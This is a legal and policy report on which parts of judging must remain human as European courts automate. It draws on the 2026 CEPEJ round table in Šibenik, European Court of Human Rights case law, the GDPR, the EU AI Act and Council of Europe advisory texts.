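# Which parts of judging must remain human when courts automate

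## The question and the terms it depends on

Court automation is the use of software for work that judges, clerks and registry staff would otherwise do by hand. It ranges from programs that number incoming cases to systems that write the first draft of a judgment. European courts already use many such tools. The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ) keeps a list and counts 176 on it, mostly from Europe, including 51 added in 2025. CEPEJ is part of the Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organisation in Strasbourg that is separate from the European Union. Member states name CEPEJ's experts, and its guidance is not binding.

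On 18 June 2026 CEPEJ opened its 46th plenary meeting, in the Croatian town of Šibenik, with a round table on the automation of court procedure. CEPEJ's *Abridged report* (2026) lists four speakers. Three described what their countries had built: Manuel Olmedo Palacios, Spain's secretary of state for justice; Ivan Crnčec, who holds the equivalent post in Croatia; and Margit Lauri, an adviser at the Estonian justice ministry. The fourth, Sonya Djemni-Wagner, is an advocate general at the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases. Advocates general there belong to the prosecution service and advise the judges on the law. She closed by setting aside the usual question of how much of justice courts can automate and asking instead, *Which part of judicial activity must remain irreducibly human?* CEPEJ used her question as the title of its account of the session (2026).

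The question arises because courts handle so many cases. In *Automate to gain efficiency, equip the judge without dispossessing them*, Djemni-Wagner reports that France's general administrative courts give 377,000 decisions a year, up 6%, the tribunal for parking charges 227,000, up 11.2%, and the national asylum court 60,000, up 6%. The civil and commercial courts give 1,887,171 decisions. On the criminal side, prosecutors and courts register 4.3 million new cases, and the courts that try mid-level offences give 614,704 decisions. The justice ministry's own services add 68,000 permits for prisoners' leave and 53,741 reports on young people. Most of these figures are given without a year. Djemni-Wagner told the meeting that all three sectors were growing, but she gave no growth rate for the civil and criminal courts. The most important figure for this report is the number of unpaid-debt cases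 French courts receive, which is over 300,000 a year. A project on consumer credit aims to automate 20 to 25% of the routine tasks in such litigation by 2030.

### Fixed rules and learned estimates

Djemni-Wagner (2026) asked the meeting to distinguish automation from artificial intelligence (AI). Her full speech, published in Greek translation on the Greek justice ministry's site as *Η αυτοματοποίηση για την επίτευξη μεγαλύτερης αποτελεσματικότητας*, defined automation as the execution of rules that legislators or legal professionals have fixed beforehand. The same input always gives the same output, and anyone who doubts a result can trace it back through the rules. She used AI to mean systems that learn from data. These systems estimate probabilities from correlations in past material, and their output always carries some uncertainty. Here, "rule-based automation" means only software that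 carries out rules written by people.

Calculating what a borrower owes is a plain case of rule-based automation. The software applies a formula to the sum lent, the contractual interest and the payments received. The French consumer-credit project uses fixed functions for this calculation and for the limitation period, the time within which a creditor must sue. As an example of AI, the Court of Cassation has since 2019 used a learning system to mask details that could identify the people in a judgment, so that the court can publish it. Nobody could list in advance every phrase that might identify someone, so the system has to estimate which ones to mask. More than 1.8 million decisions are now online.

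Djemni-Wagner's own example of "pure automation" fits her definition badly. Since 2020, the tool has sent appeal briefs to the right chamber of the Court of Cassation, a job for which an official once had to know nearly 200 subject codes. A single data scientist built it in two months and trained it on fifteen years of routing decisions by court staff, and its success rate is above 90%. That training makes it AI, and she also called it "frugal AI". The label matters to anyone buying software. Asking a supplier whether a person wrote the rule is more useful than asking whether the same input gives the same output, since a trained classifier that nobody updates will usually pass the second test too.

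The French project combines the two technologies. A language model extracts information from scanned bank papers, and fixed functions then do the calculations. Djemni-Wagner argued that this division neutralises the risk of hallucination, the tendency of generative AI (AI that produces new text or other content) to present invented material as fact. That seems right for the arithmetic, but if the model extracts the wrong date for the first missed payment, the function will work correctly and still produce the wrong limitation period. Protection against that error has to come from human validation, in which a person checks an output before it takes effect. The project includes this check at each critical stage.

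### One debt case, act by act

The table below follows an ordinary civil case, such as a bank suing a borrower for €6,000 in unpaid consumer credit. CEPEJ's *Study on the Length of the Stages of Civil Proceedings* (2026), which draws on nine courts in eight countries, divides such a case into stages from the service of the claim to the filing of an appeal. The table uses those stages and adds the acts before and after them. It shows a typical division of labour, but states differ on almost every row.

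| Act | Who usually performs it | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Filing the claim | The bank or its lawyer | Nothing; it opens the case |
| Registering the case | Registry staff | Nothing about the debt |
| Assigning it to a judge | Court president, or staff who apply a roster | Who will decide |
| Serving the claim on the borrower | Registry, post, enforcement agent or the bank's lawyer | When her time to reply starts |
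| Checking identities, signature, missing papers, limitation period and sum | Clerks and judge | Often nothing, but an expired limitation period can end the claim |
| Default judgment, if she does not reply | Judge, or in some states a court officer | The debt |
| First hearing and timetable | Judge | The points in dispute and the order of work |
| Hearing the evidence | Judge, sometimes with an expert | The basis for the findings of fact |
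| Judgment | Judge | The debt, with reasons |
| Sending the file to the appeal court | Registry staff | Nothing |
| Appeal | Appeal judges | Whether the judgment stands |
| Enforcement | Enforcement agent | Nothing new about who owes what; it turns the judgment into money |

Adjudication, which means finding the facts, applying the law to them and giving a binding, reasoned decision, takes up only a few of these rows. Much of the rest is case management, which means organising cases before and around the decision. Many case management tasks, such as numbering files and delivering documents, were never done by judges, so judges lose no power when software takes them over. CEPEJ found that in Italy the parties are entirely responsible for serving documents, and in England and Wales an electronic portal serves them automatically once a party has appointed a lawyer.

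This suggests a reasonable first answer to Djemni-Wagner's question, which is to automate everything except the decision itself. Crnčec's *Automated preparation of decisions, fully digital personal bankruptcy cases* presents a similar division, in which software handles the phases of procedure and judges concentrate on their own work. But some steps that formally decide nothing can settle the case in practice. In the Slovak Republic, service through an official electronic mailbox takes effect 15 days after dispatch even if the recipient has never opened the message. In Portugal, if a defendant does not respond after valid service, the court treats the claimant's allegations as proven and can give a written judgment without a hearing. A borrower who never saw the claim may therefore lose because of a mistake at a step that looked clerical. Because service can have this effect, courts can set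 aside a default judgment if service was improper, and Finnish courts first verify that the defendant received the papers and knowingly chose not to answer. Checking whether the limitation period has expired is arithmetic, but it too can defeat a valid debt.

The rows for the judge's own work are also mixed. According to CEPEJ, judges spend more time writing judgments than on anything else in civil proceedings. In repetitive cases, judges in Germany and Italy already adapt their own templates, so part of the text is not new thought. Some work that only the judge does produces no decision. For example, courts in Germany and Portugal reported that conciliation by judges commonly settles 30 to 40% of civil cases. When witnesses contradict each other, courts still prefer to hear them in person, because the judge has to assess their credibility.

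Not every human decision-maker in a court is a judge. In *Is Croatian Legislator Redefining the Notion*, Grbić and Bodul examine Croatia's simplified consumer bankruptcy procedure, in which a judicial adviser conducts the proceedings and decides the case. The legislature adopted such measures to relieve overloaded judges, which is also the usual argument for software. When an adviser decides instead of a judge, a person has still looked at the debtor's file. Reserving an act for a human therefore protects something different from reserving it for a judge, and a ministry has to choose which it means.

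The fair-trial guarantee covers enforcement, the last row, even though enforcement is not part of the judge's decision. The European Court of Human Rights settled this in 1997 in *Hornsby v. Greece*, as UIHJ (2026), the international union of the judicial officers who carry out judgments, recalled after the Šibenik meeting. A state that automates its courts up to judgment has therefore dealt with only part of what it owes the parties.

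### Who decides, and with how much help

A court can arrange the work in three ways for any act that decides something. In an automated decision, software issues an order with legal effect and nobody examines the individual case. This is most likely with payment orders, which a court issues on the creditor's application alone and which lapse or become ordinary cases if the debtor objects. Estonia comes close to this. AI Justice Atlas' *Estonia* (2026) describes a semi-automated procedure for civil claims of up to €8,000, in which a computer generates orders based on what the parties have supplied.

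In an assisted decision, a system first prepares material or a draft, and then a judge decides and signs. The French ministry is testing an assistant that compares the two sides' submissions and marks where they disagree. In *Towards fully digital courts with AI*, Lauri named initial drafts of judgments as part of Estonia's next step. In an unaided human decision, which is the older arrangement, the judge works from the file itself. She may well use a word processor and a case-law database, but she has no system-made summary or proposal about the particular case.

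These arrangements do not correspond to the two technologies. A payment order that software issues under fixed rules is an automated decision, although the software may be entirely transparent. A judge who signs a text drafted by generative AI has made an assisted decision, although the tool is much less predictable. So a minister who says that the courts use no AI has not said whether a person looks at each case. An assurance that a judge signs everything does not show how carefully the judge reviews it, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough independent checking. Even a judge who approves every draft unread is, on paper, making assisted decisions.

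### Human for now, or human whatever the machine can do

"Must remain human" can mean that machines are not yet good enough, or that the act should stay with people even if they were. Djemni-Wagner's presentation uses both meanings. On one slide, she promises judges more time for "the legal reasoning that only a human can do", which is a claim about machines and might turn out to be false. Towards the end of the speech, she said that the issue is also what a democratic society agrees to entrust to AI, which no test of accuracy will settle. Her closing remark, that the question becomes more central as the tools become more powerful, fits only the second meaning, because under the first, better machines would reduce the human part without anyone needing to decide what it should be.

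CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), adopted six months earlier, contain the same mixture. They advise against using generative AI to interpret recent legislation, since a model may not have been trained on it. A supplier could remove that objection by retraining the model. The guidelines also say that deciding whether a law complies with the constitution exceeds the current capabilities of AI, but that the matter would belong to human judgment even if this changed, because it concerns how citizens have decided to govern themselves.

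In this report, the human core means the set of judicial acts that no automated process should perform, however well it could perform them. It excludes acts reserved for people only because the software is still unreliable. Those acts may need an equally firm rule today, but the rule should have a review date. Otherwise, a ministry may end up defending a permanent ban when the reason for it no longer applies.

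### Why the question falls to ministries

Three of the four speakers in Šibenik worked for governments, which reflects who makes the choices about court automation. Justice ministries draft the procedural law that sets who may issue a payment order, when documents count as served and what a judgment must contain. CEPEJ wants procedural law to determine the use of AI in advance too, so that judges need not switch it on case by case. In Spain, automation now reaches payment-order procedures, and *Main successes and latest automation developments in Justice in Spain* (Olmedo Palacios, 2026) lists the legal certainty provided by Royal Decree-Law 6/2023 among the conditions for success.

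In many states the ministry also buys or runs the software. In *46th CEPEJ plenary meeting*, the Croatian Ministry of Justice, Public Administration and Digital Transformation presents the Croatian tools at the round table as its own activities. In Estonia, ministry adviser Margit Lauri has represented the client and product owner of the Court Information System since 2005, according to the OECD's *Margit Lauri*, so she presents the courts' needs to the developers. Italy's justice ministry tested Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the judges' governing council then considered the results and issued new recommendations, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Justice*. The European Commission funds the French consumer-credit project, and the firms PwC and Sopra Steria are partners in it.

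The pattern has exceptions. Denmark and Finland are represented in CEPEJ by their court administrations, and the Court of Cassation built its routing tool in-house. But where the ministry controls both the law and the software, its officials can decide part of what stays human in a technical specification without noticing. They do this, for instance, when they choose whether a judge sees the draft before or after opening the file, or whether an order goes out without anyone looking at it.

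## What binding European law requires of a court

A ministry that writes such a specification must follow the treaties, EU law and national statutes that limit which judicial acts a court may automate. But no binding European text explicitly requires a judge to be human. The closest rule protects people under arrest. Whether a human must decide an ordinary debt case depends on how judges have interpreted the word "tribunal", on data protection law, and on whether the losing side can take the case to a real court afterwards.

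### What counts as a tribunal

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds all 46 Council of Europe states, entitles anyone facing a criminal charge or a dispute over civil rights, such as one over a debt, to a fair hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law". The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg rules on complaints that a state has violated this right. EU members have the same duty under Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that protection under the Charter must not fall below the level the Strasbourg court requires.

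The European Court of Human Rights described at length what a tribunal is in *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020). Iceland's justice minister had filled four seats on a new court of appeal with candidates whom an expert committee had ranked too low for a post. One of the four sat on the appeal of a man convicted of driving offences. The man complained that the court was not "established by law", and he won.

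In that judgment the Court first defined a tribunal by its function, which is to determine matters within its competence on the basis of legal rules and after a prescribed procedure. A good program might do that, but the Court added requirements that fit a program much less well. It held that the very notion of a tribunal requires judges selected on merit, meaning moral integrity as well as technical competence. It described independence as partly "a state of mind", meaning a judge's imperviousness to outside pressure. In older cases the Court also considered how long the members hold office and whether a judge had shown personal prejudice.

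One can argue from these passages that Article 6 presupposes human judges. Moral integrity and a state of mind are attributes of persons, and only persons go through an appointment that tests for them. The Court also quoted an opinion in which the Consultative Council of European Judges (CCJE), an advisory body of serving judges, traced each judge's authority to his or her own lawful appointment. Legal scholars have taken up the argument. Farooqui, a law professor at the University of Sharjah, cites Górski's *Why a Human Court?* (2023) and a 2025 chapter by Zou and Lefley on the "right to a human judge", whose title is phrased as a question.

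It is fair to doubt whether the European Convention on Human Rights requires a human judge. Its fair-hearing guarantee does not use the word "human", but the drafters of 1950 had no reason to consider any other kind of judge, so little can be inferred from the omission. In *Ástráðsson*, the Icelandic case, everyone whose appointment was at issue was a person. The Court was distinguishing properly appointed judges from improperly appointed ones, and lawyers should be slow to treat its words as a ruling on machines. The Court also reads the Convention as a "living instrument", in the light of present conditions, and in *Ástráðsson* it said the requirements were meant to shield judges from improper influence and maintain public confidence. Someone who favours automated courts could argue that software serves the first purpose better than a judge who wants promotion. I would not expect that argument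 to succeed where the ministry runs the software.

The human reading is the more natural one, but it is still an inference the Court has never had to confirm. The phrase "established by law" has a more immediate effect. It covers the composition of the bench in each case, and the European Court of Human Rights has listed earlier breaches that included a panel with too few members, lay judges who sat without a legal basis, and a court administrator who conducted proceedings without authority under national law. Using software without such authority would almost certainly breach Article 6 too. A court therefore cannot start issuing automated decisions on its own initiative, however good its program, because the legislature must first provide for them.

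### What the Strasbourg Court has decided about technology

The European Court of Human Rights has not ruled on whether an automated or AI-drafted judgment satisfies Article 6. Its *Dialogue between judges 2025* (2025) records a seminar on 31 January 2025 at which Judge Saadet Yüksel said the Court had not yet heard a case directly related to AI and human rights, though she expected one. There appears to have been no such ruling since. At the same seminar Marko Bošnjak, then the Court's president, asked whether AI should assist judges in deciding or drafting, and called the question "more of a moral than technical one".

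The European Court of Human Rights has, however, ruled on older technology. Its registry collected these judgments in the *Background paper for the Judicial Seminar 2025* (2024), warning that they do not prejudge future AI cases. Two concern access to a court. In *Xavier Lucas v. France* (2022), a lawyer had filed on paper because the compulsory online form had no entry for his type of application. The Court of Cassation held that he should have filed electronically anyway. The European Court accepted compulsory electronic filing in principle, but found a violation because the French court had ignored the practical obstacle. In *Farcaş and Others v. Romania* (2018), creditors of an insolvent company could learn of court documents only from a bulletin. They could not afford the paper version and had no internet access to read the online one. The European Court found that their right of access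 had become illusory.

Other cases concern evidence that software has sorted or produced. In *Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland* (2019), prosecutors used a search program to sift a mass of bank data. The Court found the trial fair overall, but considered it an important safeguard for the defence to help set the search criteria. By analogy, a borrower should be able to question how a system selected the papers the judge reads.

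The Council of Europe's *Relevant human rights and principles*, a page of guidance on AI in the administration of justice, goes further than these judgments. According to the guidance, each party should know what role a system plays in the case, what criteria it applies and how it might affect the outcome. The guidance also calls for human oversight of decisions as part of access to a court, but it cites a data protection treaty and no Strasbourg judgment for this, which suggests there is little case law on the point. The case law on speed is firmer. Since *Nideröst-Huber v. Switzerland* (1997), a court may not cut short the parties' right to comment on the material before it merely to save time.

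### An automated first decision and a judge afterwards

States have long let bodies that are not courts take the first decision in minor cases. The leading judgment is *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), about a driver who hit a parked car and received a fine of 60 marks from an administrative authority. The Strasbourg Court classed the fine as a criminal penalty, so Article 6 applied. It still accepted that a state with very many minor offences may let officials decide them, provided the person can challenge the decision before a tribunal that meets Article 6. The Court found a violation only because Germany had charged Mr Öztürk for his interpreter.

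That later tribunal must have full jurisdiction, which means it must be able to examine the questions of fact and law that matter to the dispute and to set the first decision aside. In *Menarini Diagnostics v. Italy* (2011), Italy's competition authority had fined a company €6 million for a cartel in diabetes tests. The Court found no violation, because the Italian administrative courts had examined the evidence and the proportionality of the fine and could have changed the fine. Judge Pinto de Albuquerque dissented because, in his view, the Italian courts had checked the authority's technical assessments without being able to replace them with their own.

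The doctrine is a plausible basis for automated first decisions. The German traffic office was neither independent nor impartial in the sense of Article 6, but its decision was lawful because it could be challenged in court. If Article 6 does not require the first decision-maker to be a tribunal, it is hard to see why it would require a person. The Court has never applied the doctrine to software, so a ministry that relies on it is arguing by analogy.

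Payment orders fit the analogy well. Suppose software orders the borrower to pay the €6,000 and she objects. In a system where the order then lapses, the bank has to prove its claim from the beginning before a judge, which gives her more protection than a review of the order would. Consumer law adds further limits, which are covered under uncontested claims.

The same design fails if the judge cannot reopen the facts. A court that hears only points of law, as a court of cassation does, lacks full jurisdiction. A judge who receives the system's calculation without the bank statements behind it, or who treats the output as a technical matter for specialists, also lacks it in practice. The disagreement in *Menarini* would then recur and be harder to resolve, because officials can at least explain an assessment when a judge asks them to. On 20 October 2026 the Grand Chamber, the largest formation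 of the European Court of Human Rights, gave an advisory opinion on disciplinary proceedings against lawyers. The Court's *Article 6 Civil* records that the request raised the absence of a remedy securing adversarial re-examination of facts and law, so this part of the doctrine is still developing.

Access can also fail when a borrower never receives the order and so cannot object to it, as happened with the Romanian creditors and their bulletin. Her silence does not clearly amount to consent, because the Court accepts a waiver of the right to a tribunal only if it is unequivocal and comes with minimum safeguards. The soundness of an automated order that becomes final because nobody replied therefore depends on whether the papers were properly served.

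A state also cannot use the doctrine to lower the standard of its ordinary courts. In *De Cubber v. Belgium* (1984), the government argued that an appeal had cured the defects of a criminal trial. The Court answered that the relaxed rule was for administrative and professional bodies, and that an ordinary court of first instance must itself meet Article 6. In *Findlay v. the United Kingdom* (1997), it held that a soldier facing serious criminal charges was entitled to a fully compliant tribunal from the start, whatever review came later. Software therefore could not convict someone of theft, even if the person could appeal. In civil claims, it is safer to let a party object and then receive a full hearing at first instance. If the state instead issues an automated judgment in a contested case and offers only an appeal, the reasoning in *De Cubber* applies.

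### People in custody

Article 5 of the Convention protects liberty, and its third paragraph comes closest to expressly requiring a human decision-maker. The police must bring anyone they arrest on suspicion of an offence "promptly before a judge or other officer authorised by law to exercise judicial power". In *Schiesser v. Switzerland* (1979), the Court held that this officer must personally hear the detainee, weigh the circumstances for and against detention, and have the power to order release. Only a strained reading of the hearing requirement would allow a program to meet it.

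In *McKay v. the United Kingdom* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights held that the first review of detention must take place within four days at most, whether or not the detainee applies for it. A state therefore cannot let software order detention and provide a judge only for those who complain, although that method works for payment orders.

Article 5(3) does not settle whether the judge may consult a risk score. The Council of Europe guidance notes that the reasoning of a detention order helps determine whether the detention is arbitrary. It warns that opaque systems make detention decisions harder to contest and may lead to unjust pre-trial detention. A judge who relied on a score that nobody could explain would struggle to write adequate reasons.

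### Data protection law and the right to reach a person

Two data protection texts deal with automated decisions directly. The older framework is the Council of Europe's Convention 108 of 1981. The Council's *Automatic Processing of Personal Data (Amending Protocol)* (2018) would modernise it into what lawyers call Convention 108+. Article 9(1)(a) of the amended treaty protects everyone against a decision that significantly affects them if it rests "solely on an automated processing of data" and nobody has considered their views.

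The condition about views weakens the right. Read literally, it requires only that someone consider the person's views, which falls short of requiring a human to decide every case. Under Article 9(2), the right also does not apply if a law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. The amended treaty is not yet in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* listed 34 ratifications in July 2026, and the protocol needs 38 parties before it can take effect among the states that have ratified it. Bulgaria, Cyprus, Estonia, Lithuania and Norway have declared that they will apply it provisionally. Estonia's declaration is the most relevant here because the country has a semi-automated procedure for small claims.

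The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is stricter. Article 22(1) gives a person "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing", including profiling, if the decision "produces legal effects concerning him or her or similarly significantly affects him or her". A court order to pay a debt has legal effects. The exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A court would have to use the last exception.

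The Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21) on 7 December 2023. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, describes it as the court's first case on that article. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score estimating how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and a lender had then refused her one. SCHUFA argued in effect that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The judges held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. They reasoned that otherwise neither company would have to answer for the automated step, because the agency would not be making the decision and the lender would not know how the score was produced.

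The judges also treated Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. They held that a national law authorising automated decisions must at least give people the right to obtain human intervention, to put their point of view and to challenge the result. The clearest binding rule for an ordinary civil case in the EU is therefore that a state may automate a decision about an individual if it passes a law allowing this, but the individual must be able to reach a person. The GDPR does not require that person to be a judge, but Article 6 does.

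*SCHUFA* raises the question of whether a system's draft already counts as the automated decision when a judge draws strongly on it. The broad reading of "decision" and the concern about evasion both suggest that it does. But the case involved two companies with a gap in responsibility between them, whereas a court that uses its own tool is responsible for both the draft and the judgment. The Court of Justice has not settled the question, which makes the quality of the judge's checking a legal issue as well as a practical one.

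The GDPR protects only individuals, so a company that owes money cannot rely on Article 22. Data protection authorities may not supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity, which leaves enforcement largely to the judiciary. Criminal cases mostly fall under a separate directive, 2016/680. Its Article 11 also bars solely automated decisions with adverse legal effects unless a law allows them and guarantees at least a right to human intervention.

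### The AI treaty that is not yet in force

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Article 5 requires states to take measures that seek to ensure that nobody uses AI to undermine judicial independence or access to justice. Article 8 calls for transparency and oversight suited to the context and the risks. Under Article 14, people affected by a system's decisions must have an effective remedy and enough information to contest the outcome. Article 15 adds procedural safeguards where a system significantly affects human rights, and the explanatory report gives human review before or after the decision as an example. None of these articles reserves judging for people, though Article 16 requires each state to assess whether some uses of AI need a ban or a moratorium.

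The treaty also does not bind anyone yet. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but in late October the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed 21 signatures and no other ratification. Since the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, none of the three required member-state ratifications had been made by then.

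Signing the treaty has some legal effect. Portfolio points to Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose. It also cites the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the treaty "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but so far mostly a signal. A justice ministry cannot yet derive a specific duty about judges from the treaty.

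### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) lists as high-risk any AI system intended to help courts, or those acting for them, to research and interpret the facts and the law or to apply the law to a particular case (Annex III, point 8(a)). This includes a tool that proposes a judgment. Article 5, which lists prohibited practices, does not ban automated judging, although since February 2025 it has banned systems that predict whether someone will offend based solely on profiling or personality traits.

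Recital 61 contains the most quoted sentence in this debate: "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals are part of a law's preamble, and the Court of Justice uses them to interpret the articles but has held that they have no binding force of their own. Recital 61 helps explain why point 8(a) covers only systems that "assist" a judicial authority. The drafters seem to have assumed that a judge would always decide, and they wrote no rule for cases where a judge does not.

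The Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that users can oversee them and are helped to remain aware of automation bias. A court that uses such a system must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under Article 86, a person adversely affected by a resulting decision may ask for an explanation of the system's role. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them, with a new date of 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III.

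Much court software will fall outside the high-risk rules. Recital 61 excludes purely ancillary work such as anonymising judgments, which France's Court of Cassation does with a masking tool. Under Article 6(3), a supplier can also argue that a listed system poses no significant risk because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not if the system profiles individuals. A tool that extracts dates from loan papers might qualify for this exemption, even though a wrong date can decide the case.

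The AI Act does not apply to rule-based automation, which falls outside its definition of AI. Article 22 of the GDPR is not limited to AI, so a ministry that issues payment orders through fixed rules still needs a statute with safeguards.

### France's statutory bar

France has had a rule on automated judging since its data protection act of 6 January 1978, long before the EU legislated. The first paragraph of what is now Article 47 provides that no court decision involving an assessment of a person's conduct may be based on automated processing of personal data intended to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the paragraph is not limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it can apply even to a judge who signs the decision herself, if she bases it on a personality score. This makes it stricter than Article 22 for sentencing or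 a custody dispute between parents.

The first paragraph of Article 47 hardly affects the consumer-credit project, because working out what a borrower owes, or whether the bank sued in time, involves no evaluation of her personality. The second paragraph matters more. It bars any decision with legal effects that rests solely on automated processing, with exceptions for certain contracts, consent and individual administrative decisions, but not for court judgments. Under the present text, France could let its software prepare 300,000 debt cases a year, but it would need to change the law before the software could decide any of them.

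## How Council of Europe advisory bodies have drawn the line

French law specifies who must decide a debt case but gives a ministry little guidance on the many tasks that come before the decision. More detailed advice is available in non-binding texts, most of them written by two Council of Europe bodies: CEPEJ, which held the Šibenik round table, and the CCJE, the advisory body of serving judges. Since 2011, the list of tasks these bodies would let a system perform has grown to include drafting the judgment, while their wording on who decides has become stricter.

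### Who sits on the two bodies

CEPEJ takes its mission from the Committee of Ministers, through which the member states' governments run the Council of Europe. CEPEJ's *2026 – 2027 Activity Programme* (2025) describes part of that mission as promoting justice "as an efficient public service". The participant list in CEPEJ's *46th plenary meeting* (2026), the abridged report of the Šibenik meeting, shows whom governments choose as their experts. Bosnia and Herzegovina and Georgia send supreme court judges, while Bulgaria, the Czech Republic and Germany send ministry officials. Two of the round-table speakers also hold office in CEPEJ. Ivan Crnčec is its vice-president, and Sonya Djemni-Wagner is a member of its bureau. Crnčec therefore helps lead the body that advises on automation while his ministry automates Croatian procedures. That gives CEPEJ practical knowledge, but also a stake in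 the automation it advises on.

The CCJE writes opinions for the same Committee of Ministers from the point of view of judges, whose work is at stake. A working group of judges prepares each opinion with an outside expert. Anke Eilers of Germany was the CCJE's president at the time of *Opinion 26*, according to the notice for it.

The people involved with CEPEJ and the CCJE overlap. Dory Reiling, a Dutch judge, wrote the preliminary report for the CCJE's 2011 opinion on information technology and later contributed to the study attached to CEPEJ's 2018 Charter. Oberto (2024) explained CEPEJ's position to a conference in Cape Town in *Artificial Intelligence and Judicial Activities*. He was then both secretary-general of the International Association of Judges and president of a CEPEJ working group. Agreement between CEPEJ and the CCJE is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected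 groups would be.

Nobody can sue a state for ignoring these texts. In its 2018 Charter, CEPEJ asked those who apply the principles to review their practice regularly, explain any failure to carry out a principle fully and add an action plan, but it attached no penalty. Courts can still give such texts legal influence, as when the European Court of Human Rights quoted a CCJE opinion in the Icelandic appointments case.

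The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of national parliamentarians, examined "justice by algorithm" in 2020. The CCJE listed the Assembly's report among the sources for its 2023 opinion. The report covers policing and criminal justice, so it is of little use to a ministry concerned with debt claims.

### What judges kept for themselves in 2011

*Justice and information technologies (IT)* (2011), the fourteenth opinion of the Consultative Council of European Judges (CCJE), dealt with electronic filing, case databases and video links. The CCJE welcomed all three but wanted to confine technology to "procedural steps leading to an individualised decision of a case on the merits". Judges themselves were to hear and weigh the evidence, determine the applicable law, and take the decision.

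The CCJE also said that technology should never deprive the parties of an adversarial hearing before a judge, the production of original evidence or the chance to call witnesses. The judge must always be able to summon the parties and ask for original documents. Aids to decision-making should be "ancillary" and should not constrain the judge. The CCJE objected to templates that another authority imposes because the computer system needs them, a warning that predates generative AI by a decade but easily applies to it.

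The opinion's main reason for having a human judge was that justice deals with people and their disputes. The CCJE thought this was clearest when a judge assesses the demeanour of parties and witnesses. That reason fits a custody dispute, which may depend on how a parent answers a question, much better than it fits the bank's €6,000 claim. The evidence in the bank's claim is a contract and a payment record, and the borrower may never appear, so reserving that case for a judge requires a different argument.

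### The 2018 Charter and its four grades

CEPEJ's first general text on AI was the *European Ethical Charter on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Systems* (2018). It contains five principles, addressed to private developers as well as public authorities:

- Tools must respect fundamental rights, including access to a judge and a fair trial.
- They must not create or worsen discrimination.
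- They must use certified sources and run in a secure environment, and legal professionals and social scientists should help to design them.
- Their methods must be accessible and understandable, and open to outside audit.
- They must remain "under user control".

The fifth principle comes closest to a rule about who decides. CEPEJ explained that it rules out a "prescriptive approach", in which a tool tells users what to do, and that users should be informed and in control of their choices. Under the principle, a judge or other professional should be able to review the decisions and data behind a result at any time, and need not follow it in a particular case. A litigant should learn whether a proposed solution is binding and whether AI has already processed the case. She should also have the right to object, so that a court within the meaning of Article 6 hears her case directly.

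That right to object shows how much automation CEPEJ was prepared to accept in 2018. The first principle even covers tools "used to resolve a dispute", provided they preserve access to the judge and the right to a fair trial. An automated first answer could therefore satisfy the Charter if the borrower knew about it and could take her case to a judge. This resembles the arrangement the Strasbourg Court accepted for German traffic fines.

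An appendix sorts uses of AI into four grades. CEPEJ encouraged better case-law search, chatbots that help people find legal information, and analysing court activity to plan staff and budgets. The second grade, possible uses that need "considerable methodological precautions", includes help with compensation scales, support for out-of-court settlement, online dispute resolution, and police tools that predict where offences will happen. In the third, CEPEJ wanted more scientific study before courts profiled judges or tried to anticipate decisions. It had its "most extreme reservations" about profiling individuals in criminal cases and about a "quantity-based norm", which meant giving each judge the mass of other judges' decisions and expecting her to follow them.

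Most of the objections concern method. CEPEJ criticised outcome prediction because counting groups of words does not reveal the real reasons for a decision. Its example was a University College London study of European Court of Human Rights decisions, in which the program did better with the facts than with the law. CEPEJ rejected criminal profiling partly because systems such as COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, had given higher risk scores to African-American defendants as a group. Better methods would weaken the first objection and perhaps the second. They would not answer CEPEJ's objection to the quantity-based norm, which is that a large number of decisions cannot add to the law or take its place.

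The entry on online dispute resolution covers platforms that settle disputes outside court. CEPEJ accepted that some might be fully automated if the litigant consented. It asked that such platforms tell people they are fully automated and avoid giving the impression of being a court, and that states consider some form of review by real courts.

The appendix does not grade software that drafts judgments, which was hardly a practical question at the time. CEPEJ found no sign that judges in member states were using predictive software daily, and mentioned a three-month trial at two French appeal courts in 2017.

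### The judges' answer in 2023

CEPEJ and the CCJE returned to the subject in December 2023. CEPEJ adopted the *Assessment Tool for the Operationalisation of the European Ethical Charter* (2023) to help courts put the Charter into practice. The sixth risk it lists is that AI might replace access to the judge.

In *Moving forward* (2023), its twenty-sixth opinion, the CCJE was open to many uses of "assistive technology". Systems could sort cases by complexity, group similar claims, find key evidence in large files and search for overlooked lines of argument. They could even assess the merits of a case or predict its outcome, so that a judge could test her own conclusion against the result. CEPEJ had wanted further research before courts tried such prediction. The CCJE did oppose predicting how an individual judge would decide.

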